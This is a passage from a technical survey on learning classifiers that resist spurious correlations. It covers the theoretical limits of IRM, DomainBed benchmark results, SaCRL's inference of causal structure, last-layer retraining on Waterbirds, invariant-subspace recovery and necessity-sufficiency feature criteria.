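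With linear mixing and a linear representation, IRM needs more than d environments, where d is the dimension of z. With that many, under mild conditions, every informative representation that satisfies the constraint ignores z. With d or fewer, if the environments' averages of z are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses z and has a lower training error than the best predictor based on s, so even a perfect minimiser of the IRM objective uses z.

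Several unstable features can add up to one that looks stable. Let z₁ be the greenness of the ground and z₂ the blueness of the sky, each with variance 1. Suppose their averages for cows are (2, 1) in one country and (1, 2) in another, and the averages for camels have the opposite signs. Each feature's link to the label changes between countries, but the sum z₁ + z₂ averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both. The best classifier on this sum is therefore the same in both countries, which satisfies IRM's constraint.

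If s has one dimension, with averages of 1 and −1 and variance 1, a predictor based on s is right 84% of the time. The sum of the two landscape features is right 98% of the time, so IRM selects it over s. In a country where both landscape averages change sign, the sum's accuracy falls to 2%. A third training country with averages of (2, 2) would reveal that the sum is unstable, because it would average 4 for cows there. With a third landscape feature, however, the learner could in general find another combination that looks stable in all three countries.

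Rosenfeld and colleagues expect z to have far more dimensions than there are environments in typical image data. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, which also covers only linear mixing, requires even more environments. Invariance methods therefore still need many environments, even though they do not recover the factors. The identifiable autoencoder behind LaCIM and iCaRL also needs more environments as the number of dimensions grows, but it allows nonlinear mixing.

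For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues found no number of environments that would be enough unless the training data nearly covered the space of possible values of z. They constructed a predictor with two modes. Near the values of z that are typical of the training environments, it uses s alone. Everywhere else, it uses both s and z, as ERM does. Almost no training example falls in the second region, so the penalty hardly registers the difference. If z has variance 1 in each of d dimensions, the share of training examples in that region is at most

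exp(−d · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8),

where ε > 1 sets the size of the first region. For d = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, this is less than one example in 10¹³. But in a test environment whose average z is far enough from all the training averages, nearly every example falls in the second region. The predictor then behaves like ERM, and if the spurious correlation reverses strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%.

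This proves that such a predictor exists and very nearly satisfies the constraint. It does not show that gradient descent would find it, and the Coloured MNIST result shows that training can find something much better. But because such a predictor exists, a low penalty on the training environments is poor evidence that a model ignores z. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in error between environments.

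### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) presents the experimental case against these methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original IRM paper, built DomainBed, a test suite with nine algorithms and seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks under the same conditions. In each experiment they kept one domain for testing and trained on the others.

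An important part of the study was how to choose settings such as λ. Training-domain selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Oracle selection instead uses held-out data from the test domain, which would not be available in a real application. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, had the highest average under training-domain selection.

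| Algorithm | All datasets, training-domain selection | All datasets, oracle selection | Coloured MNIST, training-domain selection | Coloured MNIST, oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection method. ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on four standard datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. Liu and colleagues compared their CSG with ERM scores that match DomainBed's on PACS and VLCS, so the CSG's gains on those datasets are at least over a strong baseline.

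The Coloured MNIST columns show that IRM's advantage depends on the selection method. IRM led ERM by almost 12 points with oracle selection but had no lead with training-domain selection. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the two original training environments, so choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data from those environments favours values that let the model use colour. Any method that gives up training accuracy for stability faces this problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings.

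The averages also hide the worst case. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) points out that only one of the three Coloured MNIST domains reverses the link between colour and label. A model that scored 10% on that domain and 73% on each of the others would average 52%, about the same as a model that guesses at random.

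IRM helped substantially on the one dataset built around a spurious correlation, but even with oracle selection it scored an average of 1.8 points below ERM on the other six.

### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful correlations

DomainBed's result is evidence against invariance methods only if its datasets contain the problem that those methods address. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two kinds of shift from the earlier OoDBench+ framework. In a diversity shift, test inputs look unlike anything in training, but the process behind the data is unchanged. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation weakens or reverses. Coloured MNIST has a correlation shift. PACS is closer to a diversity shift, because sketches look different from photographs, but knowing that a picture is a sketch does little to help predict whether it shows a dog or a horse.

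Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, proposed a way to check for harmful correlations. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate outside it, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. A harmful spurious correlation should break this pattern, because a model that exploits it becomes more accurate on the training distribution but less accurate outside it. The researchers derived conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the pattern, so those datasets are poor tests of robustness to spurious correlations.

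Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, another benchmark suite. It gives chest X-rays as an example of a harmful correlation. In one dataset, many images of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can miss patients who have not yet been treated.

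Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later qualified the audit in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which the usual pattern reverses, so that higher accuracy on the training distribution predicts lower accuracy on the group. They found such groups, some containing more than half of the test set. Some benchmarks therefore contain harmful correlations, but averaging over the whole test set conceals them. A search like this could find some groups by chance, but the examples within each group were semantically similar, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

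The amount of data also affects the comparison with ERM. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports results on a version of Coloured MNIST. With 500 training images, IRM scored 72.0%, ERM 69.0% and a model trained on greyscale images 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91.0%, 90.0% and 93.0%. Scores above 75% mean shape was more informative here than in the standard version, so ERM could learn to use it with enough examples.

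DomainBed shows that invariance methods improve little on ERM when only the style of the images changes, but it is weak evidence that ERM is safe when a spurious correlation reverses.

### The robust predictor is unique, but its representation is not

A perfectly robust predictor need not contain the true factors. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) proved this in an idealised setting in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*. The hidden causes s = (s₁, …, s_n) produce the input x = g(s) through a one-to-one mixing function g, and the label is y = f(s) + noise, where the noise has mean zero. In each environment, an intervention sets all the hidden causes to values a = (a₁, …, a_n). The environments include every possible choice of a, and no intervention acts on the label directly. The aim is to find the predictor h(x) with the smallest worst-case squared error.

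Under the intervention a, the image is g(a) and the label is f(a) + noise. Since the noise has mean zero and does not depend on a, the expected squared error is

(f(a) − h(g(a)))² + variance of the noise.

The first term is zero for every a if h = f∘g⁻¹, which recovers s from the image and applies f. The worst-case error of this predictor is the noise variance, which no predictor can improve on. Any other predictor differs from it on at least one image g(a), and has a larger error under the intervention that produces that image. So the robust predictor is unique on the images g can produce.

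The same argument shows why the representation is not unique. Take any invertible function Ψ of the hidden causes. Then

f∘g⁻¹ = (f∘Ψ⁻¹) ∘ (Ψ∘g⁻¹).

A model can compute Ψ(s) instead of s and undo the change in its final layer. Its predictions then match, in every environment, those of a model that computes s, so no test of their robustness can distinguish the two models.

The proof still works if f ignores one of the hidden variables, which can then serve as z. Suppose y = s + noise. One model represents the image as (s, z) and predicts from the first number. Another represents it as (s + z, z) and subtracts the second number from the first. Both are perfectly robust, but the first number in the second model depends on z. Using that number elsewhere as the causal factor would bring the spurious correlation back.

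Requiring f to be linear does not solve the problem. If y = s₁ + noise, a model can replace s₂ with s₂³, or with any other invertible function of s₂, without changing the final layer. Bing and colleagues prove that a linear f constrains only one direction of the representation and leaves the remaining n − 1 free.

### What recovering the factors adds

Prediction alone does not require recovering the factors. As Bing and colleagues note, the error depends only on the combined function from image to label. Their uniqueness result is far from practice, however, because it assumes infinitely many environments, with every hidden cause set to every possible value. With finitely many environments, the learner has to extrapolate, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' two-mode predictor is an example of how that can fail.

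Recovering the factors is useful when the data or the task do not suit the invariance approach. With only one environment, IRM reduces to ERM because its constraint has nothing to compare, whereas CSG can still identify s if its theorem's assumptions hold. Recovery also helps with ambiguous images. The best reading of a blurred digit can change with the prior, and a model with separate factors can adjust to this, as CSG-DA does, while a predictor that must give the same answer everywhere cannot. Separate factors also allow a researcher to change z, generate the new image and check whether the prediction changes, or to reuse s for another label.

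These benefits require assumptions that IRM does not make about the causal graph, the noise and the distribution of the factors. Bing and colleagues consider several ways to make recovery possible in their setting, such as assuming linear mixing together with sparse causal links, or having at least as many observed labels as hidden causes. The model must also account for the whole image, including parts unrelated to the label.

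Methods that recover the factors share the weakness that Rosenfeld and colleagues found in IRM. The identification theorems for the CSG and LaCIM assume that the model fits the training distribution exactly, which would rule out a model that behaves differently in rare regions. But a trained network fits only approximately. A network that separates s from z on typical images and mixes them on rare ones would fit the training data almost as well as one that separates them on all images.

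## When the direction of causation is unknown: SaCRL

Domain-adversarial training, its class-conditional variant and IRM each require a different distribution to stay the same across environments. The right requirement for a task depends partly on whether the features cause the label or the reverse. Most methods assume one direction or leave the choice to the user. Structure-agnostic causal representation learning (SaCRL), a method from October 2026, tries to infer the direction from the data while it trains the predictor.

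### Labels as effects and labels as causes

When an annotator labels an animal by its shape, the shape causes the label. A disease causes its symptoms, so a model that diagnoses it from symptoms predicts a cause from its effects. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call predicting an effect from its cause causal, and the reverse anti-causal. They count recognising handwritten digits as anti-causal, because the intention to write a 7 produces the image.

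In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) suggest testing the direction of causation by asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing a scan would change an outline that someone draws on it by eye, so in that task the image causes the label. It would not change a pathology result from the laboratory.

In an anti-causal task, the input does not contain the label's causes. The stable part consists of the label's effects, such as the symptoms. In this section, s therefore stands for the part of the input that z does not affect, whether that part causes the label or results from it.

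Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, 45% of patients are ill with the symptom and 5% are well with it, so a patient with the symptom has a 90% chance of being ill. In a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, 9% are ill with the symptom and 9% are well with it, so the chance is 50%. The disease produces the symptom equally often in both clinics, so P(s | y) is stable, but P(y | s) changes with the base rate.

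Bayes' rule corrects for this, since the symptom multiplies the odds of disease by 9 at any base rate. A new clinic's base rate can be calculated without diagnoses. If a share p of its patients are ill, a share 0.1 + 0.8p have the symptom, so a clinic where 18% have the symptom must have a base rate of 10%. Schölkopf and colleagues describe this kind of correction from unlabelled inputs. It works if different base rates always produce different distributions of inputs.

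In the CSG, hidden factors cause both image and label, but this does not avoid the problem because the model still assumes that P(y | s) is the same everywhere.

### Three structures and their invariances

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) showed that the right training penalty depends on the causal direction. It assumed the learner is given z or a stand-in for it. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) derived similar results for a learner that is given only environment labels. In its model, a hidden common cause u links z to the label, and environments differ only in how often each value of u occurs. This model allows three causal structures.

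| Structure | Causal links | Example | Same in every environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | y causes s; u affects y and z | Eye disease damages blood vessels, while room lighting also changes the photograph | P(s given y) |
| Confounded descendant | s causes y; u affects s; u or s affects z | LaCIM's animals and landscapes, which both depend on the outing | P(y given s) |
| Confounded outcome | s causes y; u affects y and z | A review's content earns "helpful" votes, while upbeat communities write cheerful reviews and vote generously | P(s) |

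Each invariance follows from how the environment can influence s and the label y. In the anti-causal structure, the environment affects s only through y, so it has no effect on s among patients with the same diagnosis. For a confounded descendant, the environment affects y only through s. For a confounded outcome, it does not affect s.

Class-conditional domain-adversarial training enforces the anti-causal invariance, and ordinary domain-adversarial training enforces the invariance for confounded outcomes. IRM enforces a weaker form of the invariance for confounded descendants.

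Even the right invariance does not always make predictions reliable. Wang and Veitch show that for confounded descendants, one predictor is best in every environment, and that in the anti-causal case, only changes in the base rate can raise the error. There is no general guarantee for confounded outcomes, because u affects the label directly and the relation between s and y may differ in every environment.

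### What the wrong invariance costs

In the two-clinic example, the symptom is the only useful feature. A method that requires P(s) to be stable wrongly rejects it because the base rates differ, as in the earlier hospital example. A method that requires P(y | s) to be stable also wrongly rejects it, because the symptom implies a different chance of disease in each clinic.

Wang and Veitch demonstrated both directions of error on the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST. The share of positive labels varied widely across their four training environments. Shape agreed with the label 75% of the time in both training and test, while colour agreed with it 80% to 95% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test.

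In their anti-causal version, shape was generated from the label. IRM still used colour, and the outputs they report imply a test accuracy of 42.5%. When they reweighted the examples to give every environment the same base rate, IRM ignored colour and reached 75%, the best possible score.

In the other version, shape came first and the label depended on it. Plain IRM now found the shape rule, while the reweighted version output zero for every input. Reweighting had made a stable feature look unstable by reducing the agreement between shape and label to 61% in two environments and 72% in the other two. Wang and Veitch point out that people routinely reweight labels when using IRM without noticing that this changes the causal assumption.

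Veitch and colleagues found a similar effect in text. They trained models to predict from a review whether the product was clothing, an anti-causal task in which z was the reviewer's sentiment. Making predictions independent of sentiment among reviews with the same label reduced the models' sensitivity to swapped adjectives, while making predictions independent of sentiment across all reviews increased it.

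### How SaCRL chooses a structure

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, train a representation φ(x) and a classifier w together and let the data decide which invariance to enforce. The method has four steps:

1. Measure how far φ violates each invariance. V₁ is the dependence between φ(x) and the environment given the label (anti-causal), V₂ is the dependence between the label and the environment given φ(x) (confounded descendant), and V₃ is the dependence between φ(x) and the environment (confounded outcome).
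2. Turn the violations into weights, α_k = exp(−βV_k) / Σ_j exp(−βV_j), so that the smallest violation gets the largest weight.
3. Train φ and w to minimise the prediction loss in the worst environment plus λ · SoftMin(V₁, V₂, V₃), where SoftMin = −(1/β) log Σ_k exp(−βV_k). In practice, they average the loss over the worst half of the environments.
4. After training, report the structure with the smallest violation.

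The measure of dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n examples, its estimate is tr(KHLH)/n², where K contains the similarity between every pair of representations, L contains a 1 for each pair from the same environment and a 0 for every other pair, and H subtracts the averages. The estimate is large if examples from the same environment have unusually similar representations. With suitable similarity functions, the true HSIC is zero only if representation and environment are independent.

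For V₁ and V₂, SaCRL regresses both variables on the one it conditions on, then applies HSIC to the residuals. This is valid if the residuals do not depend on the conditioning variable. Environment labels are categories, so apart from degenerate cases, V₁ meets this requirement only if every environment has the same base rate. In the two clinics, V₁ would be positive even for the symptom, even though the symptom satisfies the anti-causal invariance exactly.

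The constant β rises during training, typically from 1 to 50. With violations of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.12, the weights are 35%, 33% and 32% at β = 1, and the largest weight reaches 98% at β = 50. Raising β gradually delays the choice of a single structure, which is useful because early estimates are noisy. On simulated data, choosing a single structure from the start reduced the share of correct identifications from 89.0% to 79.5%.

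### The theorem and its assumptions

Behnam and Wang's theorem concerns representations whose worst-case training loss is close to the best possible. Among these, some representation can make the violation of the true structure's invariance zero, while the violation of each wrong invariance is at least η/2. The gap η is the smallest violation of a wrong invariance that a predictive representation can achieve. With n examples per environment, the probability of choosing a wrong structure is then at most

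6 · exp(−nη² / (2048κ⁴)),

where κ² bounds the similarity function. For κ = 1 and η = 0.1, bringing this bound down to 5% takes about 980,000 examples per environment.

The theorem also requires that P(x), P(x | y) and P(y | x) all vary across environments. If P(x) were the same everywhere, for instance, every representation would be independent of the environment, and V₃ would carry no information. Behnam and Wang suggest checking for this variation before training and removing any structure whose invariance cannot be tested with the data. However, this check can remove the correct structure. If the symptom were the whole input, P(x | y) would be the same in both clinics, and the check would exclude the anti-causal structure that produced the data.

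A more serious problem is that the proof assumes that s itself is nearly optimal in training. In standard Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, so this assumption can exclude shape in the very situation the method is meant for.

### What rules out a constant representation

A representation that gives every input the same value is independent of the environment, both overall and given the label, so it satisfies two of the three invariances. Behnam and Wang state that it satisfies all three, but the third, for the confounded descendant, holds only if the label has the same base rate in every environment. Conditioning on a constant leaves the label's overall frequency, which was 50% in one clinic and 10% in the other.

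The theorem excludes constant representations by considering only predictive ones. In training, the prediction loss has to exclude them, with help from a starting point trained by ERM. In standard Coloured MNIST, the cross-entropy loss is 0.69 for a constant and 0.56 for the shape rule, so a perfectly invariant shape representation has a lower total loss than a constant. But at λ = 5, the largest value that Behnam and Wang tried, the constant has a lower total loss than any shape representation whose smallest violation exceeds 0.026.

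Such collapses do occur with invariance penalties. When Veitch and colleagues set the penalty too high on a task about the logical relation between two sentences, the model gave the same answer to every input, and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

### Whether three structures are enough

Behnam and Wang say the three structures cover every case if the learner observes only inputs, labels and environments, and if environments act only through hidden confounders. Wang and Veitch's proof covers fewer cases, because their definition also excludes those where u confounds s with the label. Behnam and Wang's example of a confounded descendant, a biomarker that shares a genetic cause with the diagnosis, seems to be one of the excluded cases. If the gene affects the disease directly and its frequency differs between hospitals, none of the three invariances holds.

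Another omission is selection bias. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If horror films get that many only when they are excellent, genre and rating become correlated in the dataset even without a common cause.

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) allows for selection and for several spurious attributes at once. It proves that no single fixed constraint works for every kind of shift. On digits with a spurious colour, a method given the relationship between colour and label scored 70.4%, while IRM scored 50.0%. When rotation also shifted, they scored 54.1% and 39.6% respectively.

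Kaur and colleagues also conclude that, in general, we cannot determine from observed data how an attribute is related to the label, so a person has to supply this knowledge. SaCRL does not need it because it assumes that η is positive, which excludes the cases where different structures fit the data equally well.

### Results

In simulations with three environments, SaCRL chose the intended structure in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 examples and at least 95% with 5,000. However, the data simulated for confounded outcomes do not match the intended structure. In those data, the noise in s varies between environments while the rule from s to the label stays fixed, so s satisfies the invariance for confounded descendants instead.

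Five tests built from published causal networks are better evidence because Behnam and Wang checked beforehand that the right invariance held and the competing one failed, although none of the tests was anti-causal. SaCRL identified the correct structure in 75% to 95% of runs, whereas always naming the same structure would be right on at most three of the five tests.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on new environments. CIRCE always enforces the anti-causal invariance. In the mixed simulations, features and label influence each other, and the percentage given for each one is the weight of the anti-causal direction. A dash means Behnam and Wang report no result.

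| Test | ERM | IRM | CIRCE | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 27.2 | 21.3 | 10.3 | 45.2 |
| Mixed, 25% anti-causal | 34.4 | – | – | 50.2 |
| Mixed, 50% anti-causal | 61.2 | 61.3 | 66.5 | 73.9 |
| Mixed, 75% anti-causal | 98.5 | – | – | 99.6 |
| PACS | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.4 | 64.3 |
| VLCS | 74.3 | 74.5 | 72.8 | 78.7 |
| Office-Home | 56.5 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 59.6 |

On Coloured MNIST, SaCRL beat ERM by 18 points but still did worse than random guessing, which scores about 50% on two classes. Behnam and Wang chose λ by oracle selection, which uses the test environment. CIRCE enforced the invariance they consider correct and came last, so the choice of invariance alone cannot explain the ranking.

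SaCRL selected the anti-causal structure in 92% of these runs, but the data give little basis for choosing a structure. As Wang and Veitch note for the two-bit version, both causal directions fit when the base rates are equal. In that case shape satisfies all three invariances, so η is zero if shape counts as predictive enough for the theorem. If it doesn't, the proof fails for the reason given above.

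The mixed simulations test what happens when no candidate structure is true. At a 50% mix, the average weights were 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so training balanced two invariances, which worked better than choosing one (72.4% against 68.6% in a separate set of runs). SaCRL still reported a single structure, the confounded descendant, in all five runs. It has a significance test to warn users when no structure fits, but the average p-value here was 0.18, too high to trigger a warning at the usual 5% level.

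That test rejected all three invariances on every PACS split. SaCRL also chose an anti-causal relation when Behnam and Wang left art or sketches out of training, but a confounded-descendant relation when they left out photographs or cartoons. The causal relation between a dog and the label "dog" presumably does not depend on which style is left out, and Behnam and Wang describe the result as only the closest fit.

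Behnam and Wang measured SaCRL's gains on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home using a frozen pretrained network with a small trainable part on top. This explains why ERM scored 23.5 points lower on PACS than it did in DomainBed. When they trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They suggest that photographs leave little room for improvement because the network was pretrained on similar images. They did not repeat the comparison on sketches, where SaCRL had led ERM by 2.9 points with the frozen network.

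## Selecting features from a network that is already trained

Behnam and Wang ran most of their image tests on a frozen network with a small trainable part on top. Other researchers use the same arrangement to counter spurious correlations with little computation. An image classifier usually has a feature extractor, which turns the image into a long list of numbers called features, and a last layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If some features carry s and others carry z, changing only the last layer's weights may be enough, without a generative model of the image. This requires information about which features carry s, and the methods differ mainly in where they get it.

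### Waterbirds and last-layer retraining

The standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with separate photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so the background matches the bird in 95% of them.

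Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked what a network learns from such data. They further trained a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, by ERM on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested it on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

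| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches bird 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches bird | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey background only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The networks trained on correlated data did badly when bird and background did not match, but without a background they recognised the birds almost as well as the other networks did. They had therefore learned the bird's features as well as the background's. A low score can also come from unfamiliar backgrounds, as the last row shows. That network had never been trained on backgrounds, so it could not have learned a correlation with them, yet it scored only 75.2% when they appeared.

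Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's output for an image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and the land behind it contributes −3. The total is −1, so the bird is misclassified. Halving the weight on the background raises the total to +0.5, which corrects the error.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, finds better weights in three steps:

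1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training data.
2. Discard the last layer and collect a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group, such as waterbirds on land.
3. Train a new last layer on this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

In the balanced set the background no longer predicts the label, so the regression gains no accuracy by using it. The table shows the results, in per cent, on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men in the data. In MultiNLI the task is to judge the logical relation between two sentences, and words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions.

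| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Average, ERM | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group, scored 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the same worst-group tests. It needs group labels for every training example, while retraining needs them only for the held-out set. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets because the average reflects the training mix, where the spurious correlation helps prediction.

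### Why retraining works

Later researchers reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, which suggested that the two-stage procedure itself had some benefit. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found little evidence of such a benefit. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both sets while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains over ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of ERM on a training set with the same ratio as the held-out set. The improvement therefore comes mainly from the balanced data, though retraining needs only a small amount of it.

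However, worst-group accuracy also depends on which images are chosen within each group. *Mind the Tail* (2026) describes ways of choosing a subset of the Waterbirds training images. A random subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and a subset with better-balanced groups gave 63.7%. With the same number of images per group as in the balanced subset, choosing easy images gave 64.0% and choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%.

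Other researchers have tried to do without group labels. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, note that the usual way of training a last layer favours small weights, which gives an advantage to features that vary more. If the background feature varies five times as much as the bird feature, a weight of 0.2 on the background has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the bird. A penalty on squared weights is then 0.04 for using the background and 1 for using the bird. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. On Waterbirds it raised the worst-group accuracy of a plain last layer by 13.5 points, and it also improved deep feature reweighting. On MultiNLI it made no significant difference to the plain last layer.

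Whitening helps only if the features that vary most are the spurious ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar assumption to detect manipulated faces in *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*. In the features of CLIP, a large pretrained image model, 32 directions account for over 75% of the variance, and the paper attributes these directions mostly to things like identity and background. The detector learns a small set of directions and deletes them. But its training objective rewards only correct labels, so training doesn't check whether the deleted directions are spurious.

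Methods that use group labels have little left to gain on Waterbirds, since retraining already matches a network trained on balanced data. Hill and colleagues add that some of the dataset's labels are wrong, so small differences between the best results mean little. Waterbirds is still used as a controlled test for methods that have less information.

### Directions that do not move between environments

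Environment labels can replace a balanced set. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) starts from the linear model that Rosenfeld and colleagues used to analyse IRM, in which only z changes between environments within a class. So if the average features of a class differ between environments, z must be the cause.

Suppose a network has two observed features, x₁ = s + z and x₂ = z. Among waterbirds, s averages 1 in both environments, while z averages 3 in environment A and 1 in environment B. The class average of (x₁, x₂) is then (4, 3) in A and (2, 1) in B. Both features' averages differ by 2 between the environments, so neither feature is stable alone, but their difference x₁ − x₂ equals s, which averages 1 in both.

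The first version of the method, ISR-Mean, does this with any number of features. It averages the features of one class in each environment, uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these averages do not vary, and trains a linear classifier on those directions alone.

The second version, ISR-Cov, uses covariances and works even if the averages stay put. Suppose s and z are independent within the class, s has variance 1 in both environments, and z has variance 1 in A and 4 in B. The covariance matrices of (x₁, x₂) and their difference are:

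| Entry | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of x₁ | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Covariance of x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Variance of x₂ | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The variance of x₁ − x₂ is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. In the last column this is 3 + 3 − 6 = 0, so the method again keeps x₁ − x₂.

With unlimited data, ISR-Mean needs d + 1 environments, where d is the dimension of z, the same number as IRM. With fewer environments, it can keep a combination of spurious features whose average happens to be the same in all of them, such as the sum of greenness and blueness in the earlier landscape example. Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, prove that with k classes the number falls to about d/k + 1, because each class has its own average. For d = 10 and five classes, that is 3 environments instead of 11.

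ISR-Cov needs only two environments, but its proof assumes that all dimensions of z have the same variance within an environment, so these variances change together across environments. If greenness became more variable and blueness did not, the method would keep blueness. Both versions also discard part of s if the causal features of a class differ between environments, as when hospitals see a disease at different stages.

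Real images do not follow a linear model, so Wang and colleagues applied ISR to the features of trained networks. On Waterbirds, they treated land and water backgrounds as the two environments. The average features of waterbird images then differ between environments along the background direction, and ISR removes the background, a labelled attribute, from the features. ISR-Mean can find only one such direction because it has only two averages to compare.

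Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 62.9% for ERM to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% when only 10% of the training images had background labels. However, a network trained from the start with more weight on the rare groups scored 87.7% using the same labels. The ranking of the two ISR versions reversed on CLIP features, where ISR-Mean raised the score from 53.0% to 71.8% and ISR-Cov only to 55.8%.

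### Necessary and sufficient features

Stability is only indirect evidence that a feature matters to the label. Wang and Jordan propose more direct criteria in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021). They call a feature non-spurious if it is a sufficient cause of the label, so that adding it to an image would make the label apply. They call it efficient if it is a necessary cause, so that removing it would make the label no longer apply. A dog's face meets both criteria for the label "dog". Grass is not sufficient, because adding grass to a picture of a cat does not produce a dog. The combined feature "dog's face and four legs" is not necessary, because a picture of a dog with one leg hidden lacks the feature but still shows a dog.

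The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) measures both at once. For a feature that is on or off,

PNS = P(label is on if the feature is on, and off if the feature is off).

It concerns two versions of the same image, and only one of them exists. But the label can be on with the feature present in only two ways, depending on whether it would also be on without the feature. It follows that

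PNS ≥ P(y = 1 | do(feature on)) − P(y = 1 | do(feature off)),

where "do" means changing the image, as opposed to picking images that already have the feature. If adding a dog's face produces the label 98% of the time and removing it leaves the label on 3% of the time, the PNS is at least 95%. For grass the difference is zero, however many dogs stand on grass in the data.

The method, CAUSAL-REP, estimates this bound from a single dataset without group or environment labels. It assumes that annotators label each image from the image alone and that no hidden cause affects both the image and its label. The CSG leaves out this arrow from x to y.

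Training data still determine P(y | x) only for the kinds of image that occur, and Wang and Jordan point out that real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. When overlap fails, for example because every desk in the training images is in an office, the effect of changing the room is unknown.

### Swapping segments of the representation

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, turn the PNS into a test on a trained classifier. They divide the representation into segments and score each one as follows:

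1. Keep the segment, replace all the others with segments from random training images, and record how often the classifier is now wrong.
2. Replace the segment, keep the others, and record how often the classifier is still right.
3. Take the worst value of each measure over the training domains and add the two. A low total means that the segment is both sufficient and necessary.

They then keep the best few segments and retrain the classifier on those. An optional third term in the score rewards segments that can be replaced without changing the prediction, which works against the second step.

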